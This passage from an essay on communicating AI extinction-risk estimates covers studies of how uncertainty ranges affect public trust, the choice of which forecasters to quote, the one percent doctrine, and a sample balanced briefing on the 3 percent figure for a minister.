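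A speaker may leave out disagreement between experts for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a range, and others saw the figure with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

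Across the experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague statement lowered trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the number and 0.21 for the people who produced it. In another test, on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers judged an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent. Those who also read "between 3.7% and 4.1%" trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as the others did.

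Forecasts seem to work similarly. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues gave some of 2,309 Britons a forecast of about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day in the following week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source. But Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 study in which a range lowered trust in scientists. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which 25 to 49 percent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of the opposite.

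Estimates of AI risk are a harder case than any of these. The COVID-19 range came from statistical models, and its top was about three times its bottom. The middle half of the AI experts' answers in the 2022 tournament ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, a factor of 48, and that range measures disagreement between people. A listener who hears it could reasonably trust the estimate less, but that isn't a reason to hide the range, because without it the listener would trust the estimate too much. A speaker who admits uncertainty is probably safer saying "from 0.25 to 12 percent" than "experts disagree".

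### Informing and persuading

Three of the researchers behind the 2020 trust experiments also co-wrote *Five rules for evidence communication* (*Nature*, 2020) with the journalist Michael Blastland. Blastland and colleagues argue that experts should aim to inform people by giving them balanced evidence, admitting uncertainty and saying how good the evidence is. Someone trying to persuade has a reason to leave some of this out.

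That standard suits a government's scientific adviser better than a campaigner. People expect ControlAI to argue for regulation, as they expect an AI company to argue for its products. But a campaigner can still mislead by presenting an argument as neutral information. The chemical plant manual advised managers to state the company's interest openly and to point people towards independent sources, including their opponents' estimates. That advice would also suit a campaigner who quotes an extinction probability.

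One test is whether the speaker would accept the same method from an opponent. An advocate who multiplies a 3 percent chance of AI catastrophe by the world's population can hardly object when a company multiplies a 5 percent chance of curing cancer by the number of patients. An advocate who complains that a company quotes AI risk per hour to make it look tiny shouldn't present a century's risk as the chance that a single flight crashes without mentioning the different time spans.

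Choosing which expert to quote can mislead more than any of this. It changes the estimate itself, so strictly it isn't a framing device. The superforecasters' figure gives 32 million expected deaths, while the figure of over 95 percent that Shendruk lists for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives nearly 8 billion. Rewording "3 percent" as "1 in 33" could not make such a difference. The Irish Times mentions nine forecasters who gave a 30.5 percent chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200. A speaker could easily shorten this to "forecasters say 30 percent".

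A fair speaker would choose a source for reasons that don't depend on its estimate. Superforecasters have better forecasting records, and Narayanan and Kapoor would trust them more than AI experts if they had to trust anyone. AI experts know more about the systems. Neither reason is clearly stronger, so the simplest solution is to quote both groups.

### If nothing happens

Even if the 3 percent estimate is right, the people who gave the warning will probably look wrong in 2100, and they may lose the trust they need for their next warning. In a history of risk communication, Fischhoff warns that the damage can be irreversible once relations with an audience go bad.

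A safe decade would be weak evidence against Hubinger's view. If an official starts out thinking that the true chance of extinction within ten years is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent, ten safe years should lower the official's confidence in the 10 percent figure only from 50 percent to about 47 percent. Shendruk's point that religions have always been wrong about the end of the world also proves little, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

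Few people will do that calculation, though. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist remembers hiding under a school desk for fear of Soviet missiles, then hearing that nuclear winter and climate change would kill everyone. He says these earlier warnings made him sceptical of those about AI. He is now changing his mind, but wants scientists to explain exactly what they fear, because few people will take their word for it. One man's column can't show how common this reaction is.

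Warnings about smaller events expected sooner would give the public something to check. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts like these, for example of how AI will affect jobs or how well it will perform on realistic tasks. Advocates could also say in advance what kind of incident would raise their estimate and what result would lower it. That would protect their credibility better than waiting until 2100, and would show whether they understand the technology.

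### The one percent doctrine

Officials can also make the opposite mistake to thresholding and round a small probability up to certainty. In November 2001 the American government was worried about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance they were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind argues that this rule shaped later decisions, including the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons the government had given as a reason for the war.

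The rule gives a 1 percent risk a hundred times its proper weight. Applied to AI, it would turn the 249 million expected deaths in the 3 percent example into 8.3 billion. It also makes probability neglect a policy, since an official would respond to 1 percent, 3 percent and 90 percent in the same way.

The doctrine gives inconsistent advice when the response is also dangerous. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that unrestricted AI causes a catastrophe, and a 1 percent chance that an attempt to stop it starts a nuclear war. An official who treats both as certain would expect a catastrophe whether or not they made the attempt. To choose, they would have to compare the probabilities and the harms, which the doctrine was supposed to make unnecessary.

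Cheney was right that a 1 percent chance of a nuclear attack deserved an urgent investigation. Like the $10 billion measure in the earlier table, an investigation costs little compared with the possible loss, but an invasion costs far more. Likewise, a small probability of AI catastrophe can justify inspecting laboratories and preparing a shutdown, while a worldwide ban would require a much higher probability.

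Fear without a plan can also stop people from acting. Véliz told The Irish Times that panic over these forecasts may leave people paralysed. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about the threat, which Forlini calls the most essential question.

### An honest version of the 3 percent

Because 3 percent was the median answer of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, an advocate can present it with a real source. A version for a minister might read:

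In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3 percent, but a quarter said 0.25 percent or less and a quarter said 12 percent or more. Superforecasters, who have good records on short-range questions, gave a median of 0.38 percent. These are personal judgements made before today's AI systems existed, and nobody has a record of predicting such events. Some researchers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, think governments should not base policy on such estimates at all. For comparison, Britain's safety regulator considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 intolerable for members of the public. Spread evenly until 2100, the experts' median is about four times that limit, and the superforecasters' is about half of it. However, the regulator designed the limit for ordinary industrial dangers, and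 the risk from AI may not be spread evenly.

This takes a little over a minute to read aloud. The two groups fall on opposite sides of the British limit, so the minister can see that their disagreement matters. An aeroplane comparison would hide this.

This version is less memorable than the aeroplane comparison, and the minister may still remember only the 3 percent. If there is time for only one sentence, it could be: "AI experts' median estimate in 2022 was a 3 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, but superforecasters said 0.4 percent, and nobody can check either figure."
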